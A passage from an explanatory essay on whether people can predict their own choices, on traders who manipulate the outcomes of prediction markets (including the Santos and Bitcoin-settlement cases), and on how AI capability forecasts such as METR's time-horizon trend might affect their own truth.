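Hájek describes another use for these credences, in a model by Brian Skyrms. You start with a probability for each option, work out how good each looks given those probabilities, raise the probability of the better ones and repeat. This can matter when your own leanings are evidence about something else. Suppose you want to avoid an acquaintance who is good at guessing which of two cafés you will visit. The more you lean towards the first café, the more likely he is to be there, so the second looks better. If the cafés are otherwise equally good, the only stable probability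 for each is 50%.

Rabinowicz had doubted that the thesis mattered much for theories of choice. Levi answered that it would rule out several of them, and he used Newcomb's problem to show why. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one alone. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice it predicts, and you think there is a 60% chance that it predicted you would take only the closed box. It follows that the chance that you will take only that box is

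0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

That is a probability for your own choice, which the thesis forbids. Levi concluded that such puzzles are not proper decision problems. But if somebody tells you directly how likely the closed box is to contain money given each choice, you can compare the choices without calculating the 58%. Levi accepted theories that use only such conditional probabilities, so his objection depends on how the puzzle is set up.

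### Doing the opposite of what you are told

People can also react to a prediction about themselves by making it false. Ismael's (2019) *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* describes a box with a red light and a green light that does this. Whichever colour you tell it that it will flash, it flashes the other, so its reaction function has no fixed point, meaning that no prediction you tell it comes true.

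The box is simple and contains nothing random. If a friend enters the prediction "green", you can write "red" in your notebook and be right every time. You fail only if you have to enter your own prediction, because it then helps cause what the box does. More information about the box or a faster computer won't help.

A forecast of your own choice is like a prediction that must be entered into the box, because you always know what you have predicted. If you are in a contrary mood, you can notice that you expect to order red wine, then order white to prove yourself wrong. But most diners have no reason to do this, and a waiter who asks "Red again?" may nearly always be right. The box shows only that a prediction can fail when the person or device it concerns has access to it, not that such predictions usually fail.

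*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the broader claim that free agents' choices cannot always be predicted, even with full information and no randomness in how they decide. Ismael's box supports this claim only when the agent learns of the prediction.

Ismael also describes the reverse case. If you ask a machine what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. This resembles Joyce's account of deciding, in which either belief about your decision would come true.

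### Credences that vanish and return

Hájek's main objection to the thesis is that it has strange consequences. While you are deciding on a wine, you are uncertain what you will choose, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. You can also judge that you are more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. If you are torn between jobs at two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, it seems natural to think you have become more likely to accept that job, even though you are still deciding.

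The thesis also implies that credences disappear during deliberation and return afterward. Suppose in the afternoon you think there is a 50% chance you will have red wine with dinner. At 7 p.m. you open the menu and start deciding, and on this view you no longer have a credence. Once you decide, it returns at nearly 100%. On the standard account, people should change their credences only when they get new evidence, but starting to think about wine doesn't seem to be evidence that would justify giving up your credence.

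The gaps in credence also extend to anything that a person knows depends on their choice. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thought there was a 20% chance that she would worry, he would be committed to a 20% chance of going to Iraq. So while he is choosing, he can't have a credence about her worrying either.

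In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common and harmless. (The title plays on Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) An airport's mechanical arrivals board briefly shows no arrival time while it is updating. Similarly, suppose a detective is 75% confident that the butler is the murderer. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. Her view on whether the butler will kill again is also unsettled. Liu and Price see deliberation as another kind of updating in progress.

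This makes the gaps less mysterious, but it doesn't show that rational people must have them. The detective could still give the police rough odds if they had to decide at 3 p.m. whether to guard the other guests.

Liu and Price therefore add an argument based on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by looking out of the window rather than by examining your mind. In the same way, you normally answer "What am I going to do?" by working out what to do.

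Liu and Price imagine a guest house owner who asks whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. While you are still deciding, the second question seems to repeat the first. An app on your phone could predict your order from your past ones, but Liu and Price argue that this prediction would not be yours in the relevant sense, because the app doesn't share responsibility for your decision.

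They think much of the remaining disagreement is about words. One person may say the detective keeps her 75% credence until she replaces it, while another calls it only a record of what she used to think. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what you will do. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting approach to credence in the 1920s, kept intentions and beliefs separate. But both held that a choice you are now making differs from an ordinary question of fact. Joyce added that, while deciding, you may ignore evidence about what you are likely to do.

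That explains much of the dispute, but the toast example leaves out what you know about your past choices. If you have ordered toast on nine of the last ten mornings, you still know this while you hesitate over the menu. You could reasonably tell the owner that you'll probably have toast, and she could start slicing the bread, even though your record doesn't settle what you should order.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

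In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. Ordering wine is too easy to show the problem, which arises with difficult resolutions, as in a case Vavova takes from a 2015 book by Berislav Marušić.

You are thinking of running a marathon, which will take months of training, and you have kept only 30% of your past exercise resolutions. You seem to be ignoring the evidence if you believe you will keep this one, but if you believe you will probably give up, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to run. Yet people make resolutions like this all the time, for example when they marry or try to stop smoking.

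Now suppose you would certainly do the training, but places are assigned by lottery and you have a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in both cases. Vavova argues that you should still treat the cases differently, because giving up is under your control and losing the lottery is not. If you treat your own perseverance as a matter of luck, you may give up when you could have succeeded. Deliberation therefore "complicates" prediction but does not make it impossible.

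It is harder to say what you should believe. Vavova tentatively suggests that you could think failure less likely than your record implies. But if 1,000 people whose records implied a 30% chance of success each believed they had a 60% chance, and only 300 succeeded, they would have been far too optimistic on average. Their predictions would be accurate only if their optimism helped about 300 more of them to keep training.

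Vavova also suggests that a past record is weaker evidence about something under your control than the odds are about a lottery. This is more convincing when you have changed something that could affect the result. If you always trained alone before and have now joined a running club, your old record may be a poor guide. If nothing has changed and you were just as enthusiastic before, 30% still looks about right.

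Vavova agrees that people should use evidence about how often others fail when they make plans. Smokers who know how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid quitting at a stressful time, so a forecast of failure can help prevent that failure.

### Two questions instead of two standpoints

Philosophers often explain the conflict between deciding and predicting by saying they belong to different standpoints. On this view, you are an agent with a free choice when seen from the inside, and an object whose behaviour someone could predict when seen from the outside. In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that the metaphor of standpoints causes more confusion than it removes.

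Hieronymi distinguishes two questions. To predict whether you will lose a tennis match, you need evidence, such as how good your opponent is, but to decide whether to lose it on purpose, you need reasons, such as saving your strength for the next match. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them completely, you won't walk intentionally until you have decided to.

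The two answers can still coexist. In another of Hieronymi's examples, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgement, so you are confident too, although you haven't decided to do it and don't yet fully see the reasons for it. As those reasons become clearer, you don't need to forget the prediction, and you may just think how well your friend knows you.

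Hieronymi also distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether you control it. If you have a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease and nothing you do can change that chance, the outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in trying to decide it. Whether you accept a wonderful job still depends on your decision, even if you are sure that you will accept.

This challenges even Levi's weak version, on which you have to regard every option as a real possibility. A defender could say that anyone who is certain has already decided. The adoption example is meant to answer this, because the certainty comes from a friend's word and not from your own reasons. Few people would be completely certain on that basis, but 90% confidence would be enough to contradict the strong version.

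### Planning around your own weaknesses

Deliberating can also involve predicting your later choices. As White notes, Spohn's and Levi's arguments don't rule this out, because they concern only the choice you are making now.

White's main example is a Mother's Day phone call. The best thing would be to call your mother and be kind, but you usually say something cruel when you call. An email would be less warm but safer. Suppose a kind call is worth 10 points, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If *p* is the chance that you will be cruel, calling is worth 10 − 30*p* on average, so the email is better if *p* is more than 20%.

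Marušić would object that people who predict their own behaviour in this way treat it as if it were not up to them. White replies that you can doubt whether a resolution made now will last through the call and still accept that whatever you say will be your choice and your responsibility.

But White doesn't think comparing average values is always enough. Pierre, for example, has promised himself nothing and expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually, because he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he may as well reveal it now, when doing so will make him popular. This seems to be an excuse, even if his prediction is accurate.

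White's explanation is that people shouldn't use their expected failures to gain benefits they would have to give up if they behaved well. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to send the email and would also be a reason to be kind on the phone. Pierre's wish for popularity conflicts with keeping the secret, so it can't justify telling the secret now. He might be justified if his reason for telling it now were that he would otherwise tell it later, when it would cause much more harm.

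Predicting that you will fail can also make failure more likely. Patty has resolved to stop smoking but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes, because she thinks she will probably start again and the packet would then save her $10. Keeping it makes it easier to start again. Suppose throwing it away would cut her chance of relapse from 70% to 65%. Doing so would cost her $6.50 on average (65% of $10), so it would be worthwhile if she valued quitting at more than $130. White is unsure whether this kind of calculation fully explains what is wrong with Patty's reasoning, or whether a commitment to quitting should also lead her to give less weight to the cost of failure.

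### When you can use a prediction about yourself

The arguments against self-prediction are strongest when you try to use the probability of a choice as a reason for making that same choice. They are much weaker for other uses, and what you can do with a prediction depends on how far you have got in deciding:

| Stage | Example | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | "I usually drink white with fish" | Choosing which wine to buy |
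| While deciding | "I'm leaning towards red, but there's a 30% chance I'll have white" | Other decisions that can't wait |
| After deciding | "I'm going to have red" | Further plans, allowing for a change of mind |

The crowding-out thesis rules out the middle row. Suppose dinner is at seven, and white wine needs an hour in the fridge. At six you are still deciding which wine to drink. Spohn is right that a 30% chance that you will choose white doesn't help you choose between the wines, but it is a good reason to chill the bottle. The strong version of the thesis implies that you could use the 30% figure only until you started thinking about which wine to choose, which is hard to believe.

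A prediction generally shouldn't affect the choice it is about, but it can be relevant if it is evidence about something other than your present choice. For example, your leaning towards one café is relevant if it is evidence of where your acquaintance will be. A prediction that you will give up halfway is also relevant to whether you should start.

The harder a decision is to carry out, the less reliably you can predict your actions from it. After you order red wine, you can be almost certain that you will drink it. After you resolve to run a marathon, your record of giving up on resolutions is still relevant, just as a company's past delays are relevant when it forecasts the release of its own product. If a friend asks whether to buy a non-refundable plane ticket to watch you run, an honest answer would include the resolutions you gave up on.

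## Prediction markets whose traders can influence the outcome

A prediction market turns people's bets into a public forecast. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 20 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain an average of 10 cents a share by buying, and anyone who thinks it has a 10% chance expects to gain as much by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, so people usually read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. *Prediction Market FAQ* gives the example of a share in "The sun will rise tomorrow", which would quintuple a buyer's money by morning if it cost 20 cents.

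This reading assumes that traders can't cause the event. Suppose the question is whether a chief executive will say "blockchain" on a conference call. If the executive buys shares at 20 cents, his purchase doesn't show that he thought he had more than a 20% chance of saying it, just as a bet on which wine you'll choose doesn't measure your credence. He may have had no plan to say it until he saw the price.

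### Misleading other traders, knowing more and causing the event

People often use "manipulation" for several practices. In *price manipulation*, a trader moves the price away from what the evidence supports, for example by spreading a false rumour and then selling to people who believe it. In *insider trading*, a trader uses confidential information to estimate the outcome better than everyone else. In *outcome manipulation*, a trader causes or prevents the event in order to win a bet on it.

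Traders can profit from manipulating an outcome even when nobody holds a false belief. The chance of the event can really be 20% when a trader buys the shares, and the trader can then make it happen. By contrast, price manipulation fails if nobody is misled, and insiders profit only because other traders have misjudged the facts.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, similarly distinguish "informational" risk, from traders who misuse confidential information, from "structural" risk, from traders who can influence the event. They explain that American commodities law, which covers these contracts, is more permissive about trading on inside information than the law on company shares. Commodities law generally prohibits such trading only if the trader deceptively obtained or used the information in breach of a duty to its source.

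Trading records alone may not show whether a trader had inside information about an outcome or helped bring it about. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) describes accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, that won 98% of their bets on the war. Either people who had learned of military plans or people who helped make them could have achieved this.

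The case of George Santos, a former congressman, involved both control over the outcome and deception of other traders. On Kalshi, another large market, traders could bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), he bought "Yes" shares and then asked on social media which suit he should wear. The price rose sharply, and he sold all his shares. The next day he called his trip "a nightmare", and the price fell. He then posted a video insisting that he would attend, which raised the price again, and about 40 minutes later he started buying "No" shares. He sold those at a profit on the day of the address, after posting that he was watching from an airport.

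Santos sold both sets of shares before the contract paid out, so he made his money from price changes. His control over the outcome still mattered, because people had good reason to believe what he said about his own plans. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, charged him with manipulation rather than insider trading. Akin Gump suggests that this was because a person cannot misappropriate their own information. An aide who secretly traded on the knowledge that Santos had cancelled his flight might have faced an insider-trading charge.

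### When the published price changes what outsiders do

Traders can also affect an event just by trading, if people outside the market react to the price. Suppose a candidate's supporters buy enough shares in the candidate's victory to raise the price from 40 to 55 cents. Journalists report that the candidate has pulled ahead, donors give more money, and the real chance of winning rises. The supporters have then paid to create a self-fulfilling forecast. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) points out that, unlike other signals that spread through the news, a market price can be moved at a known cost in dollars.

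The evidence for this route is indirect. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which uses a computer model to study wealthy, biased traders, cites research suggesting that opinion polls can influence elections through bandwagon effects. Market prices might do the same, but that claim would need separate evidence, since voters may care less about what traders think than about how other voters plan to vote.

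A distorted price is more likely to affect outsiders if it lasts. Earlier research found that attempts at manipulation had only brief effects, because better-informed traders bet against them. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model in which the effects can last, partly because traders learn from the price and so mistake a manipulator's purchases for evidence. The model predicts that manipulation will be harder when a market has more traders and when they learn less from the price.

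If a company will cancel a project when the price of on-time completion falls below 30 cents, a manager in a rival department could sell shares to get it cancelled. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who have this kind of stake in a decision. Managers who use the price to make decisions can protect themselves by distrusting it, but they then lose useful information. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market.

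### How many shares make causing the event profitable

Suppose causing an event costs $1,000, including effort and any risk of punishment, and shares cost 20 cents. Each share brings a profit of 80 cents if the event happens, so a trader who buys 1,250 shares and causes the event breaks even:

$1,000 / $0.80 = 1,250.

Those shares cost only $250. If the trader bought 10,000 shares for $2,000, they would make $8,000 on the bet, or $7,000 after paying to cause the event.

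The threshold depends heavily on the price:

| Price of a share | Shares needed to cover a $1,000 cost | Cost of those shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1,053 | $53 |
| 20 cents | 1,250 | $250 |
| 50 cents | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| 90 cents | 10,000 | $9,000 |

A trader with a small sum to bet profits most by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* concludes that if all outcomes are equally easy to bring about, prediction markets reward people for causing the least likely one, which makes the world less predictable.

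Most people can only make an event more or less likely. If each share pays $1 when the event happens, spending $1,000 to raise its chance by *d* is worthwhile on average only for a trader who holds more than 1,000/*d* shares. For an increase from 20% to 30%, that is more than 10,000 shares. One vote is so unlikely to change the result of a large election that no realistic bet would justify spending $1,000 on that vote.

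Position limits can keep a trader from holding enough shares to profit by causing the event. If nobody may hold more than 1,000 shares, a trader who buys at 20 cents can make at most $800, which doesn't cover the $1,000 cost of causing the event. But two traders who each bought 1,000 shares and split the cost would make $300 each. A limit set in dollars allows more shares when the price is lower. With a $200 limit, a trader can buy 1,000 shares at 20 cents but 4,000 at 5 cents, enough to make $2,800 after paying to cause the event.

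**Liquidity**, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much, also limits the reward. Suppose the price starts at 20 cents and rises by one cent for every 100 shares someone buys. A trader could buy up to 8,000 shares before the price reached $1, paying 60 cents on average, and make $3,200 by causing the event. If the price rose by a cent for every 20 shares, the trader could buy only 1,600 shares and make at most $640, so they would lose money if causing the event cost $1,000. Small markets therefore give traders less incentive to cause the event than large ones do, although their prices are cheaper to move.

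**The number of people able to act** can raise or lower the risk. If any one of 50 employees could delay a product, and each has a 2% chance of being willing to do it for the money, the chance that at least one will be willing is 64%. If 50 people would have to act together, the plan is much harder to carry out.

Other traders may also expect manipulation. Suppose everyone knows that one anonymous trader can cause the event for $1,000 and can buy up to 5,000 shares. If they were sure this trader would act, they would bid the price up to nearly $1, leaving too little profit to make acting worthwhile. At 80 cents the trader just breaks even. That price is accurate if the trader acts 75% of the time, because the event's overall chance is then

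75% + 25% × 20% = 80%.

A price of 80 cents would thus be an accurate forecast of an event that would have had a 20% chance without the market.

### Employees betting on their own project

Companies have used prediction markets to ask employees whether a project will finish on time. The employees know a lot about the project, but they can also speed it up or delay it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modelled this problem in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, which they believed was the first formal analysis of it. In their model, traders start with different opinions, receive private information and can each pay to raise or lower the project's chance of success, with large changes costing disproportionately more than small ones. The model excludes price manipulation by assuming that traders take the market price as given.

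Employees who bet on a project's success try to help it, and those who bet on its failure try to hinder it. Part of this effort cancels out and is wasted. For example, one employee might work weekends to meet the deadline while another is slow to approve the work.

The remainder usually doesn't cancel out. With two equally cautious traders, their combined effort somewhat raises the chance of success when the price is below 50 cents and somewhat lowers it when the price is above 50 cents, but never by enough to move the price past 50 cents. Suppose the optimist thinks the project has a 40% chance and the pessimist thinks it has a 10% chance. In the model, a given effort multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, the optimist's effort raises their estimate from 40% to 50%, while the pessimist's lowers theirs from 10% to about 7%. Because the optimist gets a bigger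 change for the same effort, they do more, and the project becomes more likely to succeed.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the price could still be a sensible estimate of the chance of success even after traders tried to influence the outcome. However, they expected this result to depend on a special assumption about how traders treat risk, and they left measuring manipulation in real companies to others. Managers also couldn't learn from the price, even if it were accurate, how the project would have gone without the market.

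In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked whether an organiser could pay for forecasts without rewarding sabotage. Suppose a company pays an employee $1,000 × (1 − the Brier score) for forecasting whether a product will launch. An employee who forecasts a 10% chance gets $990 if the launch fails but only $190 if it succeeds, and so gains $800 by sabotaging it. If the company adds a $1,000 bonus for a successful launch, the employee gets $1,190 for success and $990 for failure. The bonus doesn't distort the forecasts of anyone who can't affect the launch, because it is the same whatever they forecast.

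The drawback is that this is expensive, because the company must offer a large enough reward to everyone who might do harm. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the cost of removing the incentive grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The cost relative to an unprotected market could therefore be about ten times as high with 200 employees as with 20.

### Colluding without speaking

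Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* models a market in which two people, Alice and Bob, decide the outcome by voting 0 or 1. Each has private information about the right answer, and the contract pays the average of their votes. Alice trades first, with an automated market maker that pays each trader for moving the price closer to the outcome. Bob may then trade too, but if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

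Under one common payment rule, a trader earns the amount by which their trade reduces the squared gap between the price and the outcome. Suppose the price starts at 0.50, and Alice moves it to 0.25. This signals that she will vote 0, because she would lose money by voting 1. If Bob then moves the price to 0 and also votes 0, Alice earns 0.50² − 0.25² = 0.1875, and Bob earns 0.25² = 0.0625. Bob could instead vote 1, making the outcome, which is the average of the two votes, 0.50. But moving the price from 0.25 to 0.50 would earn him the same 0.0625. If Alice had moved the price below 0.25, he would have earned more by voting against her. She therefore leaves Bob just enough profit that he doesn't gain by voting against her, and keeps three-quarters of the total.

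The traders never have to speak to each other, and the vote may have nothing to do with Bob's information. The final price and the outcome are both 0, so the forecast looks perfect. But someone who wanted to know the right answer to the question put to the vote would learn very little from it.

The result changes if Bob is unlikely enough to trade, because Alice then has to predict his honest vote. The price she chooses is her real estimate of the outcome, and if her information is relevant to Bob's, observers can work out what she knew. But Bob's chance of trading may have to be very low. In one example with this payment rule, Alice behaves this way only if it is below about 5%.

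The model fits an earlier experiment in which students could bet on the ratings they and other students would give their instructors, but Chakraborty and Das did not test its predictions on real traders. The model also describes an extreme case, since Alice and Bob control the whole outcome. Chakraborty and Das show that when the outcome also depends on other people who vote honestly, Bob's trades can reveal his information again.

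### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence from a real market concerns bets on the price of Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket introduced a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was worth more at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone with a stake in the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the period ended to push its price above or below where it started.

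In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract's launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even and a small push was most likely to decide it. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds. If the orders had reflected real news about Bitcoin, the change should have lasted.

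Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but in the periods classed as manipulated, it lost 34% of the time if the late trading pushed against it. They identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in these periods over about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

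These figures don't prove intent. Dai and colleagues chose the accounts because they had made money in those periods, so some of the owners may have been lucky. Large late orders could also overturn a bet even if the people placing them had no stake in it. But these possibilities don't easily explain why so many large orders arrived just before the contracts ended, or why there were more of them when a push was most useful.

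A rule change provides a better test. In August 2026, soon after news reports about the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds. Moving the price for ten seconds now changed the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but they made only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Earlier good luck could account for some of that drop, but it would not explain why the late orders on Binance also subsided.

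### Words and reports

Manipulating Bitcoin takes money, but in some markets one person can decide the outcome while spending almost nothing. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended the company's earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), people had bet $84,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket on which words speakers would use during the call. Armstrong settled some of these bets in a few seconds, and he didn't need to hold any shares in these markets to do so. Speaking took so little effort that someone with even a handful of shares could have found it worthwhile.

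Other contracts depend on what somebody reports. In one case, about $14 million in payouts depended on a journalist's article about where a missile had struck, and bettors threatened him to make him rewrite it. As with predictions of recorded crime, they could affect the outcome by changing the record, even though they couldn't change where the missile had landed.

### Making manipulation harder

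The most direct remedy is to exclude people who have control over the outcome. Kalshi bans traders who have any influence on an event, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under this rule, it suspended two political candidates for five years for trading on their own candidacies and fined them about $2,200 and $6,200. It also banned Santos for life and fined him $71,356, as WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports. In a separate settlement, the CFTC made him give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years on the exchanges it regulates.

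Read literally, Kalshi's rule would stop people from trading on an election in which they could vote. Exchanges also can't easily tell whether a friend is trading on someone's behalf, and a trading ban doesn't stop people like Armstrong from deciding a bet without trading. In a company's internal market, excluding everyone who could affect a project might exclude nearly everyone who knew how it was going.

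Position limits reduce what one account can win, but traders can get around them by using several accounts or cooperating. Strict limits also reduce what honest, well-informed traders can earn, which gives those traders less reason to correct a bad price.

Exchanges can **avoid events that one person controls**. In September 2026, CFTC staff told them to treat contracts on whether someone will say a word or attend an event as presumptively open to manipulation. *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges now have to make a stronger case before listing these contracts. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes an earlier advisory in which the agency raised similar concerns about contracts that might settle on a single player's injury. Avoiding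 such events addresses the cause of the problem, but it also rules out some of the questions people most want answered, such as whether a president will resign.

**Settling on an average or total** has the best evidence behind it, which comes from Polymarket's change to its Bitcoin contract. A contract on average rainfall at 50 weather stations is harder to manipulate than one on rainfall at a single station, where a trader could tamper with the gauge. But many important events, such as a company releasing a product by June, don't have a natural average.

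Supporters of prediction markets often reply that ordinary financial markets also reward people for causing harm, and that the law usually prevents the harm. *What are prediction markets?* suggests testing this argument on sports betting, a prediction market that has grown very quickly. Akin Gump points out that usually only a fairly small group of insiders can affect the value of a company's shares, whereas prediction market contracts can depend on the choices of ordinary people, and regulators can't watch all of those people.

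### When influence is welcome

Sometimes the organiser wants traders to change the outcome, and the market works as a prize paid only for success. Suppose a council wants someone to clear a beach by June, which would cost $1,000. It offers 1,500 shares at 20 cents each, and each will pay $1 if the beach is clean by then. Someone who buys them all and clears the beach makes $1,200 on the shares, or $200 after the cost of the work. If nobody clears it, the council keeps the $300 from the shares.

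The council has to sell somebody enough shares to make clearing the beach profitable. If ten people each bought 150, each would gain $120 from a clean beach, and none would spend $1,000 to clear it alone. They might all wait for someone else to do it. The council should also keep the other side of the bet, because if people could freely bet against a clean beach, some of them could profit by dropping litter.

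A commenter replying to *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* offers a broader defence, arguing that someone who controls an event makes the price more accurate by trading on it, as any other good forecaster would. This is true if the trader buys openly and early enough for the price to rise before other people rely on it. Someone who sees a price of 95 cents and plans for a clean beach will be right, even if the trader cleaned it only because of the bet. But people who planned when the price was 20 cents may have judged the evidence well and still be wrong. A council couldn't learn from either price whether volunteers would have cleared the beach without payment.

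## Forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

Many of the people who read forecasts about artificial intelligence also build AI systems, pay for them or regulate them. These forecasts can therefore reach people with a lot of control over the outcome, although some are much more likely than others to affect their own truth. Four questions help to rate any AI forecast:

| Question | Suggests a larger effect | Suggests a smaller effect |
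|---|---|---|
| Does it reach people with control over the outcome? | Developers, investors or officials hear it | Only bystanders hear it |
| Do they believe it enough to act? | It changes what they expect | They distrust it or already expected the same |
| Can they change the outcome before the forecast resolves, meaning before it turns out true or false? | They have years to act | The work is already finished |
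| Do their reactions push the same way? | Nearly everyone speeds up, or nearly everyone slows down | Some speed up while others slow down |

If the answer to any of the first three questions is a clear no, the forecast will have almost no effect, however strong the other answers are. The last question is about the direction of people's reactions, because large reactions that cancel out can leave a forecast influential without changing whether it comes true.

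### Benchmark scores and METR's trend

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. One of the best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On a new, harder set of tasks, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

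Forecasts of such results rate low on the grid if they look only a few months ahead. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

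Opus 4.6 came out less than two months after Cotra's forecast, so its developer, Anthropic, had probably done most of the work on it before the forecast. Developers had more time to affect the December result, but the forecast gave them little reason to do anything new, because a company trying to overtake its rivals already wants its next model to be as capable as possible.

Even a real effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a forecast led a company to release a model two weeks early. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would raise the record time horizon on a given date by about 9%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide for a change that small to show.

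The doubling time is easier to judge than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of "24 hours by December" might therefore come true or fail because of how METR measures human task times, even if no developer reacted to the forecast.

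### The effect of the benchmark itself

METR's time-horizon graph reaches people with control over AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared it repeatedly, and that a Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the whole tech world can seem on some days to be waiting for the graph's next update.

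This attention doesn't show that anyone's forecast affected the results. Even without a forecast, developers may work on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark because a high score attracts customers.

Suppose a model would score 50% on a benchmark if its developer had never heard of the benchmark. The benchmark is famous, so the developer trains the model on similar tasks, which would raise the score to 70%. An analyst then publishes a forecast of 75%, which prompts the developer to spend another week on those tasks, and the model scores 71%. The forecast added one point, because without it the benchmark would still have existed and the model would have scored 70%. Someone who used 50% as the baseline would credit the forecast with 21 points, 20 of which came from the benchmark.

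The two effects are harder to separate for METR's graph, because anyone can extend the trend line to get a forecast. Researchers could publish forecasts for a random subset of many similar benchmarks, then compare those benchmarks with the rest. Without such an experiment, the claim that the trend line itself speeds up AI is conjecture.

A forecast of a benchmark score also differs from a forecast of ability, because training a model on tasks like those in the benchmark can raise its score more than it improves the model's work elsewhere. Extra police patrols can similarly raise recorded crime without an increase in actual crime.

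### Moore's law as a precedent

People who believe an AI trend is self-fulfilling can point to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that many people think drove the industry it described. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, after co-founding Intel, he predicted that the doubling would slow to about every two years.

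The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes Gordon Moore's revised prediction, known as Moore's law, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came close to agreeing when he said that the law eventually "almost drove the semiconductor industry" instead of only tracking it, as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

The forecast could plausibly have had this effect because making a new generation of chips takes compatible machines and materials from many firms. A firm that finishes its new machine two years before the matching materials exist has spent its money too early, and one that finishes two years late loses its customers. Each firm therefore wants to be ready when it expects the others to be, and a forecast they all know gives them a date. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes the historian David Brock's view that the leading firms in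 effect "legislated" the law because it helped them coordinate.

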